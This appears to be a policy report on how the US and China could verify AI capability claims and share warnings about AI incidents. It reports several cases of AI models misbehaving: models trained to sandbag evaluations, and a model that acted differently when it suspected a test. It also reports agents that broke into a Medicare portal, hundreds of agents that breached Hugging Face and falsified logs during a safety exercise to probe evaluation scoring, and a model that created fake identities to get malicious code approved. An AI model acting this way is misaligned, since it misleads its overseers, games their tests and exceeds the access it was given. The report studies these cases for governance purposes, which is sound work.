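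Even with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the investigators classified only two of the five correctly. But training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying which models were sandbagging. That may be enough for government talks, because a visiting team mostly needs to know the model's best performance. However, the host would have to let the team retrain its model.

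The false accusations are a serious problem for diplomacy. Suppose a test detects 60% of states that have a capability but also flags 30% of innocent states. If each state is as likely to have the capability as not, one in three flagged states would be innocent. Taylor and colleagues also caution that ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of investigators are too few to estimate a detection rate.

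A model that recognises a test may also change its behaviour without the developer planning it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can distort results in both directions, since a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it has noticed that a simulation has no real consequences.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), some experiments found that test awareness changed behaviour, by amounts and in directions that varied between models. Another found that adding or removing a model's remarks about being in a test had at most a small effect on its answers. In the robot-safety tests of *SayDo* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed that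 it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. In one episode, though, it remarked that refusing might be the correct answer in a test, then went ahead with the hazardous task.

Most of this evidence is about what models choose to do, so it is more relevant to claims that a model refuses dangerous requests than to claims that it could not fulfil them. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that developers should narrow their safety claims once they know that a model behaves differently under test. Governments could do the same by saying that a model "did not" do something in certain tests, rather than that it "cannot".

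A government could also hand over the wrong model. This can happen without deceit, since developers often change a model after outside testers see it and before they release it. A dishonest government could submit a weaker model and keep using the stronger one.

Undeclared models are harder to deal with, because even a perfect test covers only the models the testers know about. Suppose half of all holders would leave their dangerous model off the list. A test that detects 95% of the dangerous models it examines would then catch fewer than half of the holders, and a pass would only lower the rival's estimate from 50% to 34%.

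Finally, a model can gain a capability after the test. One that fails to break into a network in March may succeed in June because its developer has connected it to better hacking tools or trained it on more examples. A test result should therefore be dated, and it would be more useful with a promise to retest after any major change. Scher and Thiergart suggest tamper-resistant records of each change to a model, which could show that the version in use differs only slightly from the one that passed.

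### Four ways to supply evidence

**Live demonstrations** suit a government that wants a rival to take a warning seriously. Visitors could bring a computer network they have just built, with flaws nobody else has seen, and watch the model attack it. If the host chose the task, it could prepare the answer in advance or have skilled people secretly help the model. A demonstration reveals how capable and fast the model is, but the host can keep its training methods secret. The visitors may also take the demonstration as a threat. A report of a real flaw in their own software would be less alarming, and their engineers could confirm the flaw, but the report would not prove that a model had found it.

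In **joint testing**, experts from both countries agree on a set of tasks and run them together. The friendly institutes' joint exercises show that testers from several countries can do this, though they were not designed to catch a cheating government. When the countries are rivals, the host wants to protect its model, and the visitors want to keep their questions secret so that nobody can train the model to fail them. Harack and colleagues include open infrastructure with secret test content among their best practices.

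Scher and Thiergart describe a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The visitors could test the model there without seeing its weights, and the host would not see their questions. The chip could also produce a hash of the model, like those Anthropic published for its unrepaired flaws, so that inspectors could check whether the model in service is the one they tested. When they wrote, this worked on only one Nvidia H100 chip at a time, and large models need many. Nvidia also had not designed the feature to resist an advanced physical attack, which a government hosting the test in its own building could attempt.

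Until such chips are secure enough, inspectors could sit beside the developer's staff while they run the tests. This needs no new technology, but it would show the inspectors a good deal about how the developer works, a risk that leads many states to refuse inspections.

A neutral evaluator could check each side's claims without revealing its secrets to the other. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief on this kind of independent checking covers how developers train a system, which capabilities it shows and whether they tested its safety properly. The evaluator would need staff skilled enough to test frontier models and independent enough to satisfy both Washington and Beijing, and few organisations have such staff.

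An outsider can also admit that a test has failed, which a government defending its own statement may find difficult. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a model's goals were safe because the model seemed to recognise the test. Such a refusal would disappoint diplomats who wanted a clean certificate, but it would make the evaluator's other certificates more believable.

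**Testing a rival's released models** requires no agreement. In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, published its tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that they performed worse than the best American models on most tasks and were easier for attackers to hijack. Because the models' weights were public, the Americans did not have to trust a Chinese statement about them.

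Beijing had less reason to trust the results, since the centre is part of the US Commerce Department, which promotes American technology abroad. But Beijing could repeat the tests on the same weights and publish any differences. China can run similar tests on American models whose weights are public, but the most capable ones are closed.

### Checking the computers

Governments could instead verify how a rival uses its computing power. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, and chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. A method called compute accounting would use this to limit the size of any secret project:

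1. The state declares its AI chips and keeps a record of the work they do.
2. Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, and check that they get the same results.
3. Power meters or devices that record network traffic show whether the chips did more work than the state declared.
4. The inspectors work out whether the remaining chip time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

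Harack and colleagues observe that the more of a limited resource a state accounts for, the less it can have left for anything secret. Such accounting is probably the closest a state can come to proving a negative, but the remainder can still be large. A state that accounts for 98% of the time on a million chips leaves the equivalent of 20,000 chips unexplained.

The state could also have chips that it never declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders could find them. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. At the equivalent of 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and the equivalent of 100 chips fits into a shipping container. In one study, a program that searched satellite images found every data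 centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state deliberately hiding its chips could have secret sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger sites would be difficult to conceal. They estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips may have no traceable owner. Their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

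Several other papers from 2025 and 2026 assess how soon methods like these could work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six layers of checks. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Baker and colleagues want the layers to be largely independent, so a state that defeats one still has to get past the rest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates individual hardware methods, including a separate processor that would record a chip's work from inside a tamper-proof case.

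| Method | What it could show | Judged readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Almost any kind of violation, if somebody talks | Less than a year (Scher and Thiergart), but of unclear effectiveness (Baker and colleagues) |
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | Usable now if nobody hides the site (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
| Matching the hash of a tested model to the one in service | That nobody swapped the model | One to four years (Scher and Thiergart) |
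| Traffic recorders and power sensors | Whether chips did only the declared work | Probably possible to evade until research advances (Baker and colleagues) |
| A recording processor in a tamper-proof case | How much computing took place, and that certain operations did not | Needs research and development (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) |
| A complete system for checking rules on data centres | Whether a state follows the rules | Not possible today, but possible after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

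These ratings are expert judgements, since nobody has tried most of the methods on a government determined to cheat. The technical work is progressing, however. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, even if the two sides did not trust each other's processors. The design is only an outline, and inspectors would still have to analyse the records. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) hopes that such tools will make claims credible without exposing secrets.

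In talks on misuse, a perfect account of a state's computing could show that nobody had secretly trained an enormous model, but not what the declared models can do. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that governments would need separate analysis to decide whether a technical rule addresses the danger they have in mind. A criminal or a spy agency can also download or steal a model and adapt it with far fewer chips than it took to train it. As training methods improve, inspectors would have to find ever smaller amounts of computing.

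The methods that rely on people are the closest to being ready, but an engineer who told a rival government about a secret project could go to prison for it. Scher and Thiergart suggest guaranteeing informants asylum and creating reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. If a government agreed to such a programme, that would be fairly strong evidence of its honesty, because it would be inviting its own staff to inform on it.

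### Nevada and Semipalatinsk, 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar dispute over nuclear tests. A treaty they signed in 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved it, largely because the two countries couldn't agree on how to measure an explosion. The US government suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. Some seismologists replied that the Americans were overestimating the size of the explosions, because shock waves travel differently through the rock at the Soviet test site.

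In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side let the other measure one of its explosions. Soviet scientists took their instruments to Nevada for a test on 17 August 1988, and Americans did the same at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The two governments signed new rules on verification in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping progress on arms control, though it wasn't the only cause, since relations were improving quickly at the time.

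The experiment worked partly because it required little of either side. They only had to compare instruments on two explosions that both knew about, not prove that they had never cheated. The instruments measured a single quantity, in a unit that everyone accepted. The 1990 rules also let the host fit devices that stopped the visitors' equipment from picking up other details of the weapon.

The United States and China could run a joint experiment of this kind even though AI capability has no standard unit like the kiloton. Each could choose a model with public weights, and testers from both countries could measure both models' cyber skills and compare results. In a second round, each side could give the other several models, some trained to underperform, as in the contest Taylor and colleagues describe. If they repeated this often enough, the two governments would learn roughly how often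 their tests miss a dangerous model, without either handing over a secret one.

### Baghdad, 2002

In November 2002 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give a complete account of its weapons programmes. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages on 7 December and said it had no weapons of mass destruction, which was essentially true. After the invasion of March 2003, American-led investigators found a few old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. They concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

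The US and British governments did not believe Iraq's weapons declaration. Iraq had denied having a biological weapons programme until 1995, when the evidence became too strong. It had also destroyed many of its weapons in secret, so it could not show inspectors what had happened to them. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council that most of the declaration reprinted earlier material and did not settle the open questions.

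The earlier arithmetic helps to explain the result. A government that is 90% sure a state has hidden weapons, and expects any state with hidden weapons to deny it, remains 90% sure after a denial. Inspectors returned in late November 2002 and carried out several hundred inspections without finding such weapons. If Washington had been 90% sure beforehand and had thought the inspections had a 60% chance of detecting a hidden programme, it should still have been 78% sure afterwards. It is also possible that no evidence, including better records, would have changed the American decision to invade.

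A government that gives up a dangerous AI project could easily end up in Iraq's position. If it simply deletes the model, it will have no evidence that it did so, and its rival will suspect that a copy survives. It would do better to invite witnesses before the deletion and keep the records of the project's chips, staff and spending. Witnesses and records could not prove that no copy exists, but they would let a rival check whether the government's account is consistent.

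Iraq's earlier lies probably hurt it more than the poor quality of its declaration. A government that expects to need a rival's trust in a crisis should start with small, accurate statements that the rival can check, such as the test scores of a public model.

### What governments can prove now

As of December 2026, a government can make several claims believable without new technology. It can prove that it has a capability by performing a task its rival chose. It can prove that a flaw exists by reporting it to someone who can reproduce it. It can also make believable claims about a model with public weights, because the rival can test the model, and about the location of large data centres that nobody has tried to hide.

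Claims about a particular unreleased model are harder to prove. If inspectors can watch the tests and retrain the model, a government can give its rival good evidence that the model did not perform a certain task on a certain date. It can't yet show with much confidence that the model in use is the one that was tested, or that the testers found everything the model could do.

No government can now prove that no AI system on its territory has a given capability, that it has no secret AGI programme, or that its spies are not using a model against a rival. Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers can make such denials more credible, and better checks on computing may eventually help with the first two. Most of the useful disclosures in talks on misuse are warnings, which are much easier to prove. When officials have to deny something, they should say which models were tested, when, on what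 tasks and with how much effort, so that the rival has a specific claim to check.

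## Setting up a channel for warnings

Warnings are easier to prove than denials, but they do little good if they reach the wrong office or arrive months late. Governments can prepare by setting up an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious AI events. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create one. By 4 December they had published almost nothing about how it would work.

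### The September agreement

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). He raised it with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, a few days before President Xi's visit to the White House. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented it as a means of communication, not a treaty. The American side kept chip export controls out of the talks. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad", and the official Chinese summary mentioned AI but not the proposal.

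Beijing accepted within a week. Late on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (SI) and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China published its version, which kept the term "AI", the next day. According to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the next exchange was to take place "by" November 2026 in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

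The White House said both countries had agreed to use the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. A Chinese spokesman called them an "important pathway" for global AI governance, with a central role for the United Nations, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A channel limited to warnings could still work, because the governments can report a break-in to each other without agreeing on global governance.

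The missing details are a bigger problem. Nobody outside the talks knows which incidents would trigger a notice or what a notice would contain (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The published texts also don't specify who will staff the channel or whether the recipient has to reply.

On 28 September, China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and He would lead the AI dialogue within the existing economic and trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives the dialogue powerful sponsors, but a trade dispute could disrupt it. If the warning line depends on the same officials, it may stop working when the two governments are most suspicious of each other.

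### Shenzhen and the missing session

It is unclear how many sessions the AI dialogue has had. The Chinese commerce ministry counted an exchange during the September trade talks as the first and expected another before the end of November. Yeni Şafak, citing the US administration, called the November talks the first.

On 10 November Bessent said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times, he repeated that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was operational.

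After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent talked mainly about the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. The Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Neither account mentions a working channel or a separate session of the dialogue, and no such session had been made public by 4 December. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange, which their wording would allow.

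That would be a poor substitute for regular meetings between the people who will send and receive the warnings. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, says the two governments need "a habit of talking" before a crisis. But according to VOA, Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

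### Two break-ins in the summer of 2026

Two recent incidents can help test any design for the channel. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September, from a message to a general e-mail address.

Nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during what was meant to be a safety exercise, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely culprits until 20 July, so for four days the public knew about the attack without knowing who was behind it.

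Both targets were in friendly countries. If they had been in China, Washington would have faced the questions below, probably without any procedure for answering them.

### Getting the facts from companies

A government can't warn anyone about an incident that its companies haven't reported. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then could they agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

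The existing rules fit the summer's incidents poorly. California's 2025 law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its definition of such an incident centres on physical harm and catastrophic risk, so a quiet break-in at a foreign health portal might not qualify. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 set a much shorter limit of one hour for serious cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, but they apply to the organisation that suffers the incident rather than to a developer whose agent causes damage abroad.

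A domestic reporting rule would have to cover harm to foreigners and name the agency that receives the reports. It should also require developers to keep records of what their agents do on the internet. Otherwise the rule would give companies a reason not to check their logs, because they would only have to report what they found.

### Which incidents to report

Published suggestions for a threshold differ widely. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital and forcing it to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson wants warnings to reach the two leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command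 or similarly critical infrastructure.

The table applies these suggestions and Bessent's September proposal to the two break-ins, as if the targets had been in the rival state. It also covers another case from 2026, in which an Anthropic model created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. The answers are judgements.

| Threshold | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Fake identities |
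|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Yes | Yes | Only if the code let the model in |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not | Doubtful | No |
| A threat to national security (Bessent) | Arguable, since it was a government system | Arguable, given the scale | Doubtful |
| Nuclear command or similar infrastructure, for a call to leaders (Sisson) | Probably not | No | No |

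Chan's threshold would keep trivial messages out of the channel, but it would probably have excluded both break-ins. Events like these are the easiest for a rival to misread, because they involve secret entry without an obvious purpose. Triolo's threshold would have covered both, but as companies run more agents, it might also produce so many notices that the important ones would get lost.

Bessent's wording leaves the most to the sender's judgment, because the sender would have to guess what the other side considers a matter of national security. An American official might see a provincial health portal as a minor website, while Chinese officials might see it as a database of citizens' medical records.

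Different thresholds for different levels of government would solve part of this. Technical staff could exchange notices about any unauthorised entry into a government system or critical infrastructure, and about unauthorised entry elsewhere if it involved many agents or an attempt to hide it. Ministers would hear if the activity was continuing or had disrupted a public service. Officials could then use Sisson's standard to decide when to wake the leaders. Under these rules, technical staff would have exchanged the first notices about both summer break-ins.

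Sisson also distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Talks on misuse need a warning threshold that covers both. Suppose an American developer notices that a customer is using its model to break into Chinese hospitals. The model is working as intended, but the hospitals need a warning as badly as if an AI agent had escaped and attacked them. The threshold should therefore depend on what happened to the target, regardless of whether a person or an AI caused it.

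### How soon and how much

The best-known precedent for an international duty to warn came from the Soviet Union's failure to warn other countries promptly about the Chernobyl accident. A reactor at the plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away set off radiation alarms, and Swedish officials began asking Moscow what had happened. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening.

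Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A member must "forthwith" notify the countries that an accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then add details such as the probable cause and the weather as they become available. Every member also names contact points that must be available at all hours.

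Separating the first notice from the full explanation would suit AI incidents well, because a developer may know that its agents entered a network long before it understands why. A first notice could contain:

- the addresses or accounts involved, and the times of the activity
- whether it has stopped, and who can stop it if it hasn't
- whether the sender believes it was an accident, deliberate misuse or something it cannot yet explain
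- what the recipient should do immediately
- a reference number and the time of the next message

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has weaknesses that negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid. It requires states to report an accident "forthwith" but sets no deadline, and it lets the state where the accident occurs decide whether other states could be affected. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source, and nobody could make it file a notice.

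Rules for reporting AI incidents need one deadline for the company and another for its government. If each had 24 hours, the US would have sent out a notice about the Hugging Face attack by 22 July, 11 days after the attack began. That is still slow, but most of the delay came before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Better monitoring might have reduced that delay, but a shorter deadline would not have helped much.

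The channel should also carry questions, because the victim will often notice a break-in before the country it came from does, as Hugging Face did. If a Chinese platform could ask through its government whether an American company's agents were responsible for a break-in, Washington could send the technical details to American developers and ask them to search their logs. The convention similarly requires a state that has reported an accident to answer requests for more information promptly.

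### Making sure somebody answers

The Medicare warning arrived at a general e-mail address, where an official could easily have taken it for a scam, since criminals also send unexpected messages saying that a network is compromised and asking for immediate action. AI-generated voices make telephone calls hard to trust too. The two governments would need to exchange cryptographic keys in advance, so that each could check the other's digital signature, and keep a backup in case someone stole a key. A signature confirms who sent a warning, but not whether its contents are true.

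Written warnings have advantages over phone calls. They leave a record, give translators time to work and keep a leader from improvising. The hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, the "red telephone" to which some commentators have compared the AI channel, was a teletype link. Operators on each side sent regular test messages, often passages of literature, so they would have noticed a broken line within hours.

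Communication lines between Washington and Beijing have usually failed for political reasons. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, US officials spent hours calling without reaching anyone who would talk to them. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. China refused the American defence secretary's call during the balloon crisis of 2023. The two countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023 but have used it little since. Meetings on safety at sea also stopped in August 2022 and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

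Military relations have since improved. Defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and the two governments are preparing a memorandum on it. UA.News calls this the working group's first meeting, but Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) calls it the fourth. The fourth is more likely, because the two militaries held talks under a similar name in 2020.

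These talks and the AI dialogue have different leaders, so the two governments must decide who would handle a warning that an AI agent had entered a military network. If the economic officials received it, they would have to pass it to the armed forces within minutes. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket launch, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. The crews thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

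Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work at the existing AI safety institutions or at new regulatory bodies. Engineers can judge a notice faster than diplomats, but they may not dare to answer without permission, especially on the Chinese side. The two governments could fix this by authorising the staff on duty to take certain steps without asking first, such as confirming receipt, asking technical questions and telling the victim which connection to block.

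Governments could keep the channel ready by copying the routine used for the UN's global directory of cyber contact points, which opened in May 2024. More than 100 states have joined. Each can list a diplomatic contact and a technical one, and UN staff send test messages and run exercises in which the contacts respond to an imaginary incident. Joining is voluntary and does not oblige a state to help. Still, if a contact fails to answer, the test reveals the problem before a real incident.

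Washington and Beijing could run a similar drill every month and a longer exercise twice a year. An exercise could reuse the Medicare case, with the portal in a Chinese province instead. Staff would soon learn whether the notice reached the right ministry and how long the translation took.

### What the recipient may do

A government that sends a warning will want to know how the recipient will use it. The recipient must be free to protect its networks and tell the victim. It should also be able to warn others who run the same software, though perhaps without naming the source. It is harder to decide whether the recipient may publicize the warning or use it as grounds for punishment. If Beijing could publicly present every American notice as proof of an American cyberattack, Washington would soon stop sending them.

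A reasonable rule would have the recipient keep a notice confidential for a fixed period, such as 14 days, unless the victim's users are in danger and need to know. The sender should not get permanent confidentiality in return for confessing. The Australian patients whose data was in the portal had a claim to know the facts that outweighed OpenAI's interest in protecting its reputation. The recipient could also promise not to retaliate during the same period, as long as the activity had stopped and the sender was answering questions.

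The channel also needs rules for replies. In 2021, a group of UN government experts recommended that a state notified of malicious cyber activity coming from its territory should acknowledge the notice, and said that doing so would not imply agreement with its contents. That distinction would make it easier for a cautious Chinese official to reply. The official could write "Received at 14:05, investigating" without admitting anything, and the sender would know that someone had read the message.

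Some warnings will be wrong. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told residents that a ballistic missile was coming, and it took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones, partly because nobody had prepared one. Governments sharing AI warnings could avoid such a delay with a standard follow-up message that includes the original notice's reference number and marks the notice as confirmed, changed or withdrawn. The sender should briefly explain any withdrawal so that the recipient doesn't suspect a cover-up.

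Senders should not face a penalty for an honest false alarm, or they will wait until they are certain. But a hospital that disconnects its network because of a mistaken warning may have to cancel surgeries, and its government will take the next notice less seriously. The two teams could review all their notices once a year, as American and Soviet naval officers did with complaints about each other's ships, and raise the threshold for sending one if too many were mistaken.

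### Accident or attack

Even a prompt and accurate notice may not convince the recipient that the incident was accidental. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologised and explained that it had relied on outdated maps. President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for about a week, and China's government never accepted the explanation. Many Chinese people still believe the bombing was deliberate.

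The Hugging Face attack would have been even harder to explain to a Chinese victim. Hundreds of agents had worked together and falsified the logs, which would look to most investigators like the work of a skilled intelligence service. METR, an American research group that tests AI models, concluded in August 2026 that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation was scored. This is probably the best explanation available, but it would have sounded like a bad excuse to the Chinese government.

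The Medicare intrusion would have looked less alarming because it involved a single agent, but the 84 days of silence would have been much harder to explain. Spies value health records, so a Chinese investigator could reasonably have asked what the Americans had done with them over the summer.

A warning is more credible if it comes before the victim finds the intrusion, because an attacker has more to lose from warning early than an honest state does. A spy agency that reports its own intrusion before the victim notices loses its access. Suppose, for illustration, that the recipient starts out thinking an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If governments warn early about 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, an early warning should lower the recipient's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to about 8%. If the victim finds the intrusion first, nearly every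 innocent government will call it an accident, but so will perhaps 80% of guilty ones, so that claim should lower the estimate only to about 44%.

A sender can strengthen its case by doing things an attacker would avoid. It could shut down the agents at a time the recipient chooses, so the recipient can watch the traffic stop. It could also list every system the agents reached, including those the victim hasn't found. For deliberate misuse by criminals, an arrest would be more convincing than either.

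Governments will find it harder to respond calmly to warnings about their own country's models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November 2026 Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used in cyberattacks. China might help stop one such attack if it were privately sent the addresses and times, but Beijing would probably treat the same claim made on television as an accusation and deny it.

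### What a warning gives away

A notice about an incident also discloses capabilities. If Washington told Beijing that an American company's agents had entered a Chinese ministry's computer systems, it would reveal that the company's models could do this without human help. It would also reveal that the company had failed to contain the agents, which might interest Chinese intelligence just as much.

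An explosion at a Russian naval test site in August 2019, which killed at least five nuclear specialists, is a better comparison than Chernobyl, where the reactor was not a secret weapon and the Soviet Union had little military reason to hide the accident. American officials concluded that the 2019 explosion involved a nuclear-powered missile. Russia gave incomplete and changing accounts, and several radiation monitoring stations on its territory stopped sending data abroad. A full explanation would have described a new weapon and its failure. The 1986 convention partly allows for this problem by making notification of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary.

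Governments can reveal less in a warning by describing the damage instead of the model. The victim needs to know which accounts the agents used, which files they touched and how to remove the agents, but usually not the model's name, training methods or instructions. Sometimes a government can't describe the damage without also revealing what the model can do. Anyone cleaning up after the Hugging Face attack had to know that the logs might be false, which alone revealed a good deal about the agents' skill.

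Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Sending warnings only to a small group of named recipients would help protect it. The governments could also send notices of routine incidents often enough that no single notice would signal an important new capability.

Once an AI system is inside someone else's network, staying silent protects less than it seems to, because the victim has the evidence and may work out within days what the system can do. A government that has just discovered such an incident should therefore consider how much the rival will learn anyway, and how much worse the incident will look if the rival finds it before being warned.

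## Agreeing rules before general intelligence arrives

Governments use an incident channel after trouble has begun. They could prevent some of it by agreeing on what nobody may build or do with AI, but they struggle to find a good time to negotiate. When a technology is new, nobody knows enough about it to write a sensible rule, and by the time the dangers are clear, one state usually has a lead it doesn't want to give up.

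David Collingridge, a British scholar, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that by the time a society understands a technology's harms, companies and habits have grown up around it, and changing course is expensive. Rival states also face the difficulty that a late rule restricts one of them more than the other. A limit on language models that break into company networks would have restricted nobody much in 2022, because no model could do it, but few diplomats would have thought of proposing one. By April 2026 Claude Mythos had completed a simulated attack of this kind, so the same limit would have restricted an American company first.

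### Why it helps not to know who will lead

States that don't know who will be ahead can sometimes accept a rule that the eventual leader would refuse. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this condition a "veil of uncertainty". Suppose a rule would oblige whichever of two states first builds a very dangerous system to hold it back for a few months and help the other prepare. Under the rule, the leader would lose 20 points and the laggard would avoid losing 50. A state with an even chance of leading expects to gain 15 points from the rule, so it should sign. Once that state knows it is the leader, it expects to lose 20 and has no selfish reason to agree.

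With these illustrative numbers, a state should accept the rule unless it is more than about 71% sure that it will lead. Overconfidence can therefore prevent a deal. If the United States and China each put their own chances of leading at 75%, both will refuse, although the two estimates can't both be right.

Rules on AI misuse can appeal to the American and Chinese governments for longer than rules on who may build what, because even a government that is sure who leads in AI does not know which country misuse will hurt. American officials sound sure that their country leads. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "obviously the U.S. is ahead", according to The Epoch Times. But nobody can predict whether criminals will first use a powerful model against hospitals in Ohio or in Sichuan.

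### Promises that a stronger state can break

Uncertainty helps governments sign an agreement, but a government that later pulls ahead may still break it. James Fearon's 1995 article on war calls this a commitment problem. A state that expects to become much stronger can promise to treat its rival well, but the rival knows that nobody will be able to enforce the promise later. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), found the same mechanism behind several different explanations of war, with the danger coming from large, fast shifts in power.

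A small example shows why speed matters. Two states, one of them declining, divide a prize worth 1 each year, and each values next year's prize at 90% of this year's. A war would settle the division permanently and give the declining state a yearly share equal to its chance of winning, minus 0.1 for the damage. Its chance is 50% today, so fighting now is worth 0.4 a year, or 4 in total after discounting.

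If the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall to 30% next year, its rival will never again have to offer it more than 0.2 a year. Even if the rival handed over this year's entire prize, peace would be worth only 2.8 to the declining state, so it would do better to fight. If its chance will fall only to 45%, the same offer makes peace worth 4.15, and the two can make a deal.

In an AI race, the declining state has options short of war, such as stealing the leader's models, sabotaging a data centre or abandoning its own safety work to catch up. President Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", according to The Epoch Times. If Chinese leaders believe him, they have little reason to trust any American promise about what happens after the win. The example exaggerates the problem by making the result of a war permanent, since rivals can copy AI models and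 close a gap. Still, it gives negotiators a reason to prefer agreements that bring immediate benefits, such as prompt warnings about software flaws, over promises of later generosity.

### Lima, November 2024

The United States and China have reached two understandings on military AI. Presidents Biden and Xi reached the first in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that states should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

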